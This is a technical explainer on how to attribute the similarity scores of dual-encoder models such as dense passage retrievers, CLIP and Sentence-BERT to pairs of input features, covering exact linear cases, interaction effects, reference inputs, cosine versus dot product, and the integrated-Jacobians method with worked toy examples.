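# Explaining the similarity scores of dual-encoder models: attribution to pairs of features

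## How a two-encoder model produces a score, and why pairs of features matter

A dual encoder is a neural network that scores how well two inputs go together, such as a question and a passage of text, or a caption and a photograph. It has two encoders, or towers, each of which takes in one input without access to the other and turns it into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. A fixed formula then combines the two embeddings into a single score. Text search, image search and the retrieval step that feeds documents to chatbots all use such scores. Explaining a score means identifying which parts of the two inputs it came from. This is difficult because the score measures a match, so the importance of a word in the question depends on some word in the passage.

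### A text retriever and an image–caption model

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built a retriever for questions about Wikipedia. It has one tower for questions and one for passages, each a separate copy of the language model BERT. BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Twelve layers of attention then mix these vectors, so that in a sentence containing "bad guy", the vector at "guy" comes to depend on "bad" and on the rest of the sentence. Each tower outputs the final 768-number vector at one special position. The score is the dot product of the question vector and the passage vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

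Their example is the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered in a sentence about Sala Baker, the actor who played "the villain Sauron". A keyword system would have trouble finding that sentence, but a dual encoder can match "bad guy" with "villain". On a set of real Google queries, the retriever placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword formula. However, the dual encoder's scores are harder to explain. A BM25 score is a weighted count of shared words, so anyone can see which words contributed to it, whereas a sum of 768 products doesn't show where the score came from.

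OpenAI's CLIP applies the same plan to pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The caption tower takes at most 76 tokens. Several versions of the image tower use the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch like a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. CLIP's score is the cosine of the two embeddings, which is their dot product after scaling each to length one.

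When both inputs are sentences, the two towers can share one set of weights, which makes the model Siamese. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) introduced a widely used Siamese model in *Sentence-BERT* and explained that encoding the sentences separately saves time. Ordinary BERT has to process the two sentences of a pair together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million passes through the network, or about 65 hours on one GPU. With separate embeddings, it takes 10,000 passes, which take about five seconds, plus a hundredth of a second to compute the cosines. Karpukhin and colleagues save time in the same way. Their system embeds 21 million passages once, in advance, and at query time it embeds only the question and looks up the nearest stored vectors. However, a dual encoder combines the two inputs only in the last multiplication, while a model that processes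 both texts together can compare their words in every layer.

Training is contrastive. CLIP takes a batch of N image–caption pairs (N was 32,768), computes the cosine of every image with every caption, and adjusts both towers to raise the N scores of the true pairs and lower the other N² − N. Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine of image i with caption j, and τ for a learned scale factor. The penalty for image i is then

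−log ( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

and a mirror-image term covers the captions. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, work out which scores would make this penalty as small as possible. Up to scale and a constant, the ideal score is the logarithm of how much more often the image and the caption occur together than they would by chance. Neither half of the pair has such a number on its own.

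### Linear towers, where the answer is exact

Suppose each tower multiplies its input features by a fixed matrix and does nothing else. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, begin from this case for a Siamese model, and it works equally well with two different towers. If the first tower multiplies its input a by a matrix A, and the second multiplies its input b by B, then

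score = (Aa) · (Bb) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ Mᵢⱼ bⱼ, where M = AᵀB.

Every term contains exactly one feature of a and one feature of b. There is no remainder, and nobody has to choose a method.

Take an M whose rows are (0.6, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), with inputs a = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0.5). One pair of towers with this M passes a through unchanged and multiplies b by M, which gives the embeddings (1, 1) and (0.55, 0.4). The contributions are:

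| | b₁ = 1 | b₂ = 0.5 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 1 | 0.6 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| a₂ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Column sum | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The four inner cells are a pair attribution, also called a second-order attribution, which divides the score among pairs of features, one from each input. The table that holds them is the attribution matrix. A first-order attribution divides the score among single features. The row sums are a first-order attribution for a, and the column sums are a first-order attribution for b. Each set adds up to the full score of 0.95, so adding the two sets together would count the score twice.

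Completeness is the property that the parts add up to the whole. For models with one input, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, a reference input meant to carry no information. For a dual encoder, the attributions must sum to the score or to a stated part of it. Completeness is useful because it gives the numbers a scale, but it is a weak requirement, since putting all 0.95 into one cell and zero into the others would also satisfy it.

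### What one value per feature hides

Imagine two models that score the same photograph against a caption containing the words "dog" and "ball". Their attribution matrices differ:

| | Model A: dog region | Model A: ball region | Model B: dog region | Model B: ball region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "ball" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Models A and B both give a score of 1. Both also assign 0.5 to each word and 0.5 to each region, so their image heatmaps and highlighted captions would look identical. These first-order maps would not reveal that Model A matches the word "dog" to the dog, while Model B wrongly matches it to the ball.

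Summing pair scores into single-feature scores loses more information as the inputs get larger. A matrix with m rows and n columns has m × n cells, but its row and column sums fix only m + n − 1 independent numbers. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CLIP model with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens. That model has 5,880 cross-input pairs, but the sums fix only 225 independent numbers. Pair scores can always be summed into single-feature scores, but they can't be recovered from the sums. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) sums over only the tokens of a chosen caption phrase to get a heatmap for that phrase.

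A first-order map is enough when one input stays fixed and the question concerns only the other. When CLIP is used as an image classifier, for example, the user writes one prompt per class and the caption tower embeds each prompt once. The score for "a photo of a dog" then depends only on the image, so one value per patch can show which patches raised it. A first-order map can also show a search engineer which sentences of a document contributed to its rank for a given query, but to learn which query word each sentence matched, the engineer needs a value for each pair of word and sentence.

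### What nonlinear towers change

Real towers differ from the linear case in ways that matter even without deep layers. If the second tower in the worked example adds a constant 0.1 to its first output coordinate, the score rises from 0.95 to 1.05. The extra 0.1 is a₁ times 0.1, so it depends on a₁ alone and would be there for any b. This is a main effect, the part of the score that a single feature contributes whatever the other features are. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) traces this vocabulary to Fisher's two-way analysis of variance of 1925, which splits an outcome into a grand mean, a main effect for each factor, and an interaction for the factors' joint effect.

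A cross-input interaction is the joint effect of a feature of one input and a feature of the other, beyond their separate effects. It can be calculated from four scores. In the modified example, where removing a feature means setting it to zero, the full score is 1.05. The score is 0.4 without a₁, 0.25 without b₁, and 0.2 without both. The interaction is therefore 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.6. The added constant cancels out, and the result matches the value in the original table.

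Researchers disagree about whether dual encoders have main effects. Moeller and colleagues write that the predictions depend only on feature interactions, because the formula multiplies the two embeddings, and Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) argue the same in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*. Baniecki and colleagues include a constant and one value per token alongside the pair terms. The small example supports including these extra terms. Multiplication rules out main effects only if a tower outputs the zero vector when its input carries no information, and nothing forces an ordinary tower to do that. Moeller and colleagues themselves subtract scores that involve reference inputs before they attribute anything, and treat the subtracted scores as close to zero.

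Attention adds a second kind of joint effect, the within-input interaction, between two features of the same input. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) shows it in two sentiment classifiers given the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer predicts positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" have a positive interaction in it although "bad" is negative. A simpler convolutional network predicts negative with 97.6% confidence and mostly picks up negative pairs such as "movie bad". The paper's other example is a network that computes exclusive-or, with a high output when exactly one of two features is on. Integrated gradients, a standard first-order method, gives the same attributions when both features are off and when both are on. When both are on, two positive effects and a negative interaction cancel, and only the interaction value reveals this. So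 even the engineer with a fixed query can miss interactions by computing only one value per word.

In a dual encoder, interactions within an input combine with interactions between inputs. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, print a token-by-token matrix for two sentences about coffee, in which "not ... good" in one sentence matches "bad" in the other. That match depends on three words, but a table of pairs has no cell for a triple, so a method whose cells sum to the whole score has to divide the joint effect between the cells for "not" with "bad" and "good" with "bad". The method determines how the effect is divided. Baniecki and colleagues list within-input pairs separately, which gives 25,425 pairs in their CLIP example, including 19,545 within-input pairs, but triples still have no cell of their own.

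Eberle and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to approximate the score around a chosen reference point. The expansion has a constant, terms for single features of each input, terms for pairs of features, and terms of every higher order. In the linear case, only the cross-input pairs remain if the reference point is zero. For a deep network, the sizes of the terms depend on the reference point, and Eberle and colleagues note that it is difficult to find one around which the expansion represents the score well. Two sound methods can therefore both be complete and still give different values for the same cell.

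### Why the embedding's own coordinates explain nothing

The score is exactly the sum of its coordinate products, of which the retriever has 768. A seemingly simpler approach is therefore to rank the coordinates by their products and look at the largest.

The linear towers from the earlier example produce embeddings (1, 1) and (0.55, 0.4), whose coordinate products, 0.55 and 0.4, add up to a score of 0.95. Rotating both embeddings by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.414) and (0.106, 0.672), with products 0 and 0.95. The score is the same, but the first coordinate's contribution has dropped from 0.55 to 0. The attribution matrix does not change, because with a rotation R in both towers, M becomes AᵀRᵀRB, and RᵀR is the identity.

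Training cannot determine the coordinates because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, rotating both towers' embeddings together leaves the contrastive loss and every similarity unchanged. Their experiments suggest that trained models do differ in this way. After centring, independently trained models of the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families differ, to a good approximation, by a single orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). A map fitted on images alone also aligns the captions. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, prove that cosine scores determine the embeddings up to a shared orthogonal map, whereas unnormalised dot products determine them only up to any invertible matrix on one tower and its inverse transpose on the other. They also used probes made for one CLIP model to read concepts from the coordinates of another. Transfer was 0.28 on the raw coordinates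 and 0.92 after fitting one rotation.

The argument applies only to the coordinates a model happens to come with, so a better set of directions may still exist. Zhao and Li whiten the embeddings, a linear change of coordinates that removes correlations. They prove that this determines the axes, except for their order and sign, if the strengths of the matches along them are all different. In their CLIP test, the six leading whitened axes accounted for 90% of the variance in whether a class was natural or man-made, compared with 48% for the leading axes of the ordinary cosine embedding. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions, are another attempt to find a better set.

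Sentence-BERT by default forms its embedding as the mean of the final token vectors, so the dot product of two embeddings equals the average of the dot products over all token pairs. These pairwise values form a token-by-token table that takes almost no extra computation, accounts for the whole dot product, and stays the same if the embedding space is rotated. Opitz and colleagues warn against reading such a table as an alignment of input words. By the last layer, attention has mixed information across tokens, so the vector at "bad" in "not bad" may already include the effect of "not".

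## Fixing what is to be explained: the score, the reference input and the units

Whoever fills in an attribution matrix, by any method, must first choose what number the cells should add up to, what it means for a feature to be absent, and what each row or column stands for. They often do this by accepting a default in the code. Each choice can change the matrix a great deal even if the method stays the same.

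### One score, or the gap between two documents

A person looking at search results usually wants to know why one passage came above another. The passage's own score can't answer that, because a score of 0.62 puts a passage first only if the others score lower. The number to explain is then the gap. For a query embedding q and document embeddings d₁ and d₂,

q·d₁ − q·d₂ = q·(d₁ − d₂).

Suppose a method divides the scores of two passages among the words of the query "cheap flights Oslo" as follows (the numbers are invented):

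| Query word | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.12 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| flights | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Oslo | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

"Flights" contributes the most to both scores but has no effect on the order. "Oslo" puts Passage 1 ahead, and "cheap" almost reverses the order.

The subtraction works because both columns concern the same query words. It also requires the same query reference in both columns and a method that is linear in the score, so that attributing the difference between two scores gives the same result as subtracting their attributions. The subtraction fails if software rescales each heatmap to its own maximum. Document attributions can't be subtracted cell by cell because the two passages contain different words. The explanation has to list each passage's words separately, adding the attributions for Passage 1 to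 the gap and subtracting those for Passage 2.

*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (Weng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that the difference matters in practice. Weng and colleagues assigned every image the caption of a different but similar image and left all embeddings and scores unchanged. In 22 image–text models, a broad measure of agreement (whether neighbouring images have neighbouring captions) kept most of its margin over random pairing, but top-one retrieval fell to about a tenth of its original value. Among the substitutions that two annotators both judged wrong, the median model ranked the assigned partner first 56.0% of the time before the swap and 2.5% of the time after it. The models put skiing photographs near skiing captions, but the ranking depends on whatever distinguishes one skiing scene from another. Weng and colleagues did not test attributions,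 but an explanation of a single score could easily consist mostly of skiing features that the runner-up shares.

A single score is the right number to explain when a system acts on it directly, for example when a duplicate detector flags every pair that scores above 0.9.

### The four-term difference

Write f(a,b) for the score of inputs a and b, and r for a reference input, such as a blank photograph on one side and an empty caption on the other. The quantity that a pair attribution can account for is

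f(a,b) − f(r,b) − f(a,r) + f(r,r).

This is because we can write f as the sum of a constant, a part that depends only on a, a part that depends only on b and a part that depends on both. The constant appears in all four terms, twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels. The part that depends only on b has the same value in f(a,b) and f(r,b), which have opposite signs. The same is true of f(a,r) and f(r,r), so this part cancels too. The part that depends only on a cancels in the same way. This leaves only the part that depends on both, measured relative to the reference. The same calculation gave 0.6 for one pair of features in the linear example, but here it is applied to whole inputs.

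With towers g and h, the expression factors into

(g(a) − g(r)) · (h(b) − h(r)).

Taking the four-term difference is the same as moving the origin of each embedding space to the embedding of the reference. Moeller and colleagues derive a matrix whose cells add up to this difference exactly, apart from numerical error. The cells add up to the score itself only to the extent that the three reference terms are close to zero.

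That needs checking for each model. Take a photograph and a caption with a score of 0.30. Suppose the caption scores 0.18 with a blank photograph, the photograph scores 0.16 with an empty caption, and the two blanks score 0.14 with each other. Then

0.30 − 0.18 − 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.10.

A photograph and a caption have a score of 0.30, and the complete pair matrix accounts for 0.10 of it. Of the other 0.20, 0.14 is the score that two blank inputs get, 0.04 comes from the caption alone and 0.02 comes from the photograph alone. If the software rescales the cells to add up to 0.30, it triples each one.

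A different reference divides the same score differently. With a second reference, the three blank scores might be 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02:

| Part of the score | First reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs blank | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Caption alone | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Photograph alone | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Cross-input interaction | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.30 |

CLIP multiplies the cosine by a learned constant before comparing captions. Baniecki and colleagues, who explain the multiplied score, give the constant as about 100 for CLIP, 117 for SigLIP and 112 for SigLIP-2. For CLIP, even an interaction of 0.10 therefore becomes 10, which multiplies the odds of this caption against a rival by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The 0.14 and the photograph's own 0.02 are the same for every caption, so they cancel in the comparison, but the caption's own 0.04 remains and multiplies the odds by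 about 55. An explanation of why this caption won should therefore report that main effect next to the matrix. Masking methods estimate it directly.

For the gap between two documents, the four-term difference becomes

[f(q,d₁) − f(q,d₂)] − [f(r,d₁) − f(r,d₂)],

where r is now an empty query. The terms with a blank document have cancelled, so nobody has to defend a choice of blank document. The second bracket is the head start that one document has over the other before anyone types a query. The cancellation does require the same blank for both documents. A padding sequence as long as the input, which Möller and colleagues use, would differ between a short document and a long one. Another way to read the formula is that the rival document itself serves as the reference for d₁.

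### Why a blank input can score high

Contrastive training does not determine where zero lies on the score scale. Adding 0.2 to every score leaves CLIP's loss unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction in the loss by the same factor. The loss is lower when true pairs score higher relative to false ones, whatever the false pairs' absolute scores.

Trained embeddings often add to this because they tend to crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading over all directions. Suppose that every sentence embedding in a Siamese model is the sum of a shared vector of length 0.8 and an individual vector of length 0.6 at right angles to it, so its total length is one. Two sentences with unrelated individual vectors then score 0.64, and so does a blank input paired with either of them. Image–text models usually have two cones, one for images and one for captions, with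 a gap between them. The gap lowers the score of unrelated pairs but doesn't make it zero. If the shared image vector and the shared caption vector each have length 0.7 and their cosine is 0.29, unrelated pairs score about 0.14.

In Siamese models that use the cosine, the reference terms cannot all vanish if the same blank is used on both sides, because f(r,r) compares an embedding with itself and is exactly 1. In the model just described, a pair of sentences that scores 0.80 has a four-term difference of 0.80 − 0.64 − 0.64 + 1 = 0.52. Unrelated sentences, which score 0.64, would still get 0.36, because both of their embeddings differ from the blank's in a common direction, away from the part specific to the blank.

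No blank scores exactly zero against everything. An embedding of length one can't be the zero vector, so the blank's embedding would have to be at right angles to every embedding the other tower produces. Möller and colleagues instead change the model and retrain it so that the reference scores zero.

### Choosing the blank

For text, the usual choices are padding tokens and attention masking. Padding replaces each word with a filler token, which the tower still processes. Attention masking leaves the words in place but stops other positions from attending to them. Baniecki and colleagues use attention masking and never mask the tokens that mark the beginning and end of the caption, so the tower still has tokens to embed when every word is masked. As alternatives, they mention deleting the words, which shifts the remaining words to new positions, and replacing them with an "unknown" token.

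For images, Moeller and colleagues use a black picture as the reference. Their formula multiplies each attribution by the difference between the input and the reference, so if someone applied it to raw pixels, the purely black pixels of a black cat would get exactly zero, even under the caption "a black cat". Baniecki and colleagues instead set hidden patches to zero after normalisation, which makes them dull grey because CLIP's normalisation subtracts an average colour. There is no reason to expect a tower to give a flat black picture and a flat grey one the same embedding. Both are also unlike ordinary photographs, so the tower is extrapolating on both.

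Some inputs can score lower than a blank. Baniecki and colleagues plot scores on a scale where the original pair is 100% and the fully masked pair is 0%, and they note that a partly masked pair can fall below zero. For example, a photograph reduced to its mismatching patches can fit a caption worse than a blank image does. A negative attribution therefore has to mean a worse match than the particular blank used gives.

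The mean embedding avoids artificial inputs. Let μ be the average embedding of many real images and ν the average embedding of many real captions. Putting them in place of g(r) and h(r) gives

(g(a) − μ) · (h(b) − ν),

which is the score, minus the caption's average score over all the images, minus the photograph's average score over all the captions, plus the overall average. In the Siamese example, where the mean is the shared vector, the pair that scored 0.80 now gets 0.16 and unrelated sentences get zero. That is much closer to what people mean by a match. The drawback is that no actual image has μ as its embedding, and a gradient method needs a reference input from which to start. One way around this is to draw many real images and captions independently as references and average the resulting matrices, since the average of their four-term differences is exactly the expression above.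 The result still depends on the collection. Against a collection of ski photographs, the skiing in a picture counts for almost nothing.

Use of the mean or a specific alternative caption as the reference helps explain why a caption fits a photograph better than others do, while masking shows how the score would change without a given word.

### Dot product or cosine

Cosine similarity divides each embedding by its own length, so the division can be treated as the last step of each tower, and the factored form of the four-term difference still holds. The difficulty is that, within a tower, the length depends on all the words, so adding one changes the share of every other word.

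Suppose a caption tower adds up word vectors, with "dog" at (3, 0) and "today" at (0, 4), and a photograph has the embedding (1, 0). The dot product is 3 for both "dog" and "dog today", so "today" contributes nothing to it. The cosine is 1 for "dog" but 0.6 for "dog today", because adding "today" makes the caption vector (3, 4), which has length 5. A method that holds the length fixed at 5 attributes 0.6 to "dog" and 0 to "today". If a method instead removes words one at a time, removing "today" raises the score by 0.4, so the method can attribute 1 to "dog" and −0.4 to "today". Both pairs of attributions add up to 0.6. The tower only adds the word vectors before normalisation, so this within-input interaction comes from normalisation alone.

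Researchers also dispute whether a cosine is worth explaining at all. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear recommender models that learn a vector for each user and each item from their dot products. Two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, all user–item dot products and therefore the model's predictions stay the same, but the cosine of the two items becomes 0.8. Under one common form of regularisation, both versions fit the training objective equally well. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues derive a solution in which the cosine between any two different items is zero. Under another common form of regularisation, which penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately, the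 solution is unique up to rotation. They expect similar or worse problems in deep models, and they name training on the cosine itself as one remedy.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) takes up that remedy and argues that the problem is the mismatch between training and use. If the loss normalises the embeddings, as CLIP's does, rescaled vectors no longer have length one, so the freedom to rescale them disappears. Normalising after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the vectors' directions. The published proof misses a case in which two items lie at 45 degrees on either side of an axis. A stretch along that axis and a matching shrink across it can leave both items at length one while raising their cosine from 0 to 0.5. This can't happen to a large and varied set of items together, and Zhao and Li's proof that cosine scores fix the embeddings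 up to a shared orthogonal map also supports Bouhsine's conclusion. The specific objection of Steck and colleagues therefore seems answered for CLIP, but it still applies to a retriever trained on dot products and searched by cosine. Even a unique cosine is not necessarily a good measure of meaning, as Steck and colleagues say of their own unique solution.

Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, add that the dot product and the cosine can rank documents differently. For a fixed query, the length of the query embedding multiplies every dot product by the same number and can't change the order, but the length of a document embedding can. They trained the retriever Contriever with only the query normalised, and it scored 33.4 out of 100 for ranking quality when ranking by dot product and 27.3 when ranking by cosine. Across six kinds of task, they found that the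 cosine suited symmetric ones such as sentence similarity, while keeping one of the two lengths suited retrieval. If a deployed system ranks by dot product, an explanation of the cosine leaves out the document embedding's length and may explain a different order from the one users saw.

### Words, patches and hidden states

The coffee matrix from Möller and colleagues has words along both edges, but the attributions are to layer nine of the network, so the row labelled "coffee" represents the vector at that position after nine layers of attention. Opitz and colleagues' warning about final token vectors applies here too, though less strongly at earlier layers. Moeller and colleagues, who attribute to the second-to-last hidden layer of CLIP by default, list the problem among their limitations.

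The choice of layer changes the attributions, even though the matrix for each layer divides the same score. In the sentence encoder S-MPNet, Möller and colleagues found that 38% of the attributions to layer 11 were negative, while 95% of those to the output vectors were positive. In one of their examples, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence. The matrices for intermediate layers show that it lowers the score, but the matrix for the output layer does not.

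People use late layers mainly because they require less computation. The method sums over steps between the reference and the input, and for layer 9 of S-MPNet, 50 steps brought the total within about 0.005 of the score. Layer 7 took 1,000 steps to come within 0.002, and earlier layers had not converged after 2,500. In a RoBERTa model of the same depth, even attributions to the input were converging after 2,500 steps, with an error of about 0.01, so the input layer is worth trying first.

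Input tokens can also be poor units for an explanation. Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, worked with a medical relative of CLIP whose tokeniser can split "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". A masking method then scores captions in which "sad" is visible and "dle" is hidden, and those scores are not very informative about blood clots. They compared four units: raw tokens, whole words, noun phrases, and phrases that a grammatical parser builds by joining words to their modifiers. They showed or hid each unit as a whole. Grouping also changes which effects count as pairs. A joint effect of "saddle", "embolus" and an image patch involves three units when the words are separate, but only two when the words are grouped. Adding up the cells of separate tokens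 afterwards, as one can with any additive matrix, does not recover that joint effect.

On 128 short captions of radiology images, the noun phrases and the parsed phrases gave the best fit to the model's scores on masked inputs. On captions of more than 30 words, parsing cut the number of units from over 70 to under 15. The parsed phrases then fit much better than raw tokens on a measure that penalises the number of terms, but that measure favours coarse units by design, and without the penalty the fits were comparable. In a test that inserts and deletes the features an explanation ranks as important, parsed phrases did better on short captions (0.79 against 0.73, with a large spread) and raw tokens did slightly better on long ones. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the raw tokens reflected the model's scattered attention to background noise and adverbs. If the model does respond to those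 adverbs, though, a faithful explanation should include them, and the cleaner explanation is missing information.

The size of the units also matters for image patches. Baniecki and colleagues explain one version of CLIP that divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and another that uses a 14 by 14 grid, so a ball that fits in one patch of the first grid may spread over four patches of the second. It therefore makes little sense to compare the attributions of single patches between the two models. Sums of attributions over the same region of the photograph are more comparable.

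### Signs that a choice was wrong

Because the towers are separate, computing the four scores takes only one extra pass through each tower, for the blank inputs. If the reference terms are far from zero, the matrix does not add up to the score, even if the method's documentation says it does. Another quick test is to repeat the attribution with a grey picture instead of a black one. If the largest cells change, they depend as much on the blank as on the photograph.

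Explaining the runner-up's score as well will often show that the first explanation was of the wrong number. If the same query words contribute most to both scores, the explanation describes the topic of the search, and the user needs an explanation of the gap between the two scores. For a cosine, a useful check is to append a word unrelated to the other input. If all the other words' shares shrink by about the same proportion, the change comes from dividing by the vector's length and is little evidence about those words.

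If we label hidden states with words, we should test those labels by changing the input. For example, we can replace "coffee" with "tea" in the sentence and recompute the matrix. If the rows for other words change as much as the row for "coffee", that row does not represent the word "coffee" alone.

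## Attributing a score to feature pairs with gradients

Integrated Jacobians extend integrated gradients from one input to two. They use calculus to compute the attribution matrix and work for any dual encoder whose towers are differentiable.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. It can be misleading as an explanation. Suppose an output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a pixel goes from black to mid-grey, then stays at 1 for anything brighter. The gradient is 0 for a white pixel, even though the output would drop from 1 to 0 if the pixel were black.

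Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, avoid this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference input r to the actual input x. The points on the line are r + α(x − r), with α running from 0 to 1, and feature i gets

(xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα.

In the pixel example, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 1, so the pixel gets the whole output. With several features, we multiply each feature's gradient by the distance that feature moves in a small step along the line, and the sum of these products is the change in the output. The changes over all the steps add up to f(x) − f(r), as do the attributions.

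For a dual encoder, applying this to the photograph while holding the caption fixed would give only one value per patch. In 2023, Möller and colleagues applied the same reasoning to both inputs to obtain values for pairs of features.

### The derivation for two inputs

They start from the four-term difference, f(a,b) − f(r,b) − f(a,r) + f(r,r). Turning each of the two changes, from blank to photograph and from blank to caption, into an integral gives

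Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ − rᵢ)(bⱼ − rⱼ) ∫∫ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ dα dβ,

where x = r + α(a − r) moves along the photograph's line and y = r + β(b − r) moves along the caption's. The mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ is the rate at which a change in caption feature j alters the gradient for image feature i. It is zero for any part of the score that depends on one input alone.

So far this would hold for any smooth model with two inputs. In a dual encoder, f is the sum over embedding coordinates k of gₖ(x)hₖ(y), so the mixed derivative is

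Σₖ (∂gₖ/∂xᵢ)(∂hₖ/∂yⱼ).

The image factor depends only on α and the caption factor only on β, because neither tower receives the other's input. The double integral therefore splits into a product of two single integrals. With 50 points on each line, computing them takes 100 tower evaluations, whereas a model that mixed the two inputs would need 2,500 evaluations, one for each pair of points.

A tower's Jacobian is the table of all its partial derivatives, with a row for each embedding coordinate and a column for each input feature. Averaging the Jacobians along the two lines gives the integrated Jacobians,

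Gₖᵢ = ∫ ∂gₖ/∂xᵢ dα and Hₖⱼ = ∫ ∂hₖ/∂yⱼ dβ,

and the cell for features i and j is

Pᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) (GᵀH)ᵢⱼ (bⱼ − rⱼ).

A linear tower has the same Jacobian everywhere, so G and H are the matrices A and B by which the towers multiply their inputs. With a reference of zero, cell (i, j) is then aᵢMᵢⱼbⱼ, as in the exact linear solution.

### Running it on a real model

The formula is easier to understand, and faster to compute, if we first add up each patch's part of it. For each patch p, we multiply the columns of G that belong to p by the matching entries of a − r and sum them to get a vector uₚ, with one number per embedding coordinate. This vector is the patch's share of the embedding, in the sense that the uₚ of all patches add up to g(a) − g(r). We compute a vector vₜ for each caption token t in the same way, and the cell for p and t is the dot product uₚ · vₜ.

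The shares uₚ do not depend on the caption, so a search engine could compute a document's shares once and reuse them for every query, as it already does with the embedding. The row sum for each patch is the patch's integrated-gradients value with the real caption minus its value with a blank caption.

The procedure for an image and a caption is:

1. Run the photograph and the blank image through the image tower up to the chosen layer, and store their hidden states.
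2. Place N points on the line between the two, and run each through the remaining layers.
3. At each point, compute the Jacobian with one backward pass per embedding coordinate, then average the N Jacobians.
4. Multiply by the difference between the two stored hidden states and sum within each patch.
5. Repeat this for the caption, and take the dot product of every patch vector with every token vector.

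In the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, a patch's hidden state has 768 numbers and a caption token's has 512. With 196 patches and 30 tokens, a table pairing every hidden number from the image with every one from the caption would have about 2.3 billion cells. Summing the cells for each pair of patch and token reduces the table to 5,880 cells. Moeller and colleagues keep the patches in their grid, which gives an array of height by width by caption length. Summing over the patches inside a box shows which words of the caption match that part of the picture.

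The backward passes take most of the time. With 50 points and 512 coordinates, each tower needs 25,600 of them, though a GPU can process many at once, and passes that only go back to a late layer are short. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) report 2 to 10 minutes for a complete run on a 48 GB GPU, depending on the size of the CLIP model. A standard PyTorch hook, which intercepts a layer's output, can insert the interpolated hidden states without changes to the model's code.

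### What happens to "not good"

A toy model shows how the integrated Jacobians distribute the joint effect of "not", "good" and "bad" among the cells for word pairs, since no cell covers all three words. Each embedding has a single coordinate, for sentiment, and each word is a variable that goes from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The first tower computes good × (1 − 2 × not), so "good" alone gives 1 and "not good" gives −1. The second tower gives −1 for "bad", so the score of "not good" against "bad" is (−1) × (−1) = 1.

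Along the straight line, the gradient for "good" is 1 − 2α, which averages 0, and the gradient for "not" is −2α, which averages −1. Multiplying by the −1 from "bad" gives 0 for the cell "good" with "bad" and 1 for the cell "not" with "bad". Other paths from the blank sentence to the full one are possible, and they give different cells:

| Path | "good" with "bad" | "not" with "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
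| "good" first, then "not" | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| "not" first, then "good" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both together, in a straight line | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three matrices are complete. The usual argument for the straight line is that it treats the features alike, which is sensible, but the choice of path is still a convention.

The 0 in the last row is the sum of two contributions that cancel. "Good" on its own mismatches "bad", which contributes −1, and half of the three-word effect of 2 goes to the same cell, which adds 1. Deleting "good" would still lower the score from 1 to 0. So a cell near zero doesn't mean that the word is irrelevant, and the size of a cell doesn't predict how deleting the word would change the score.

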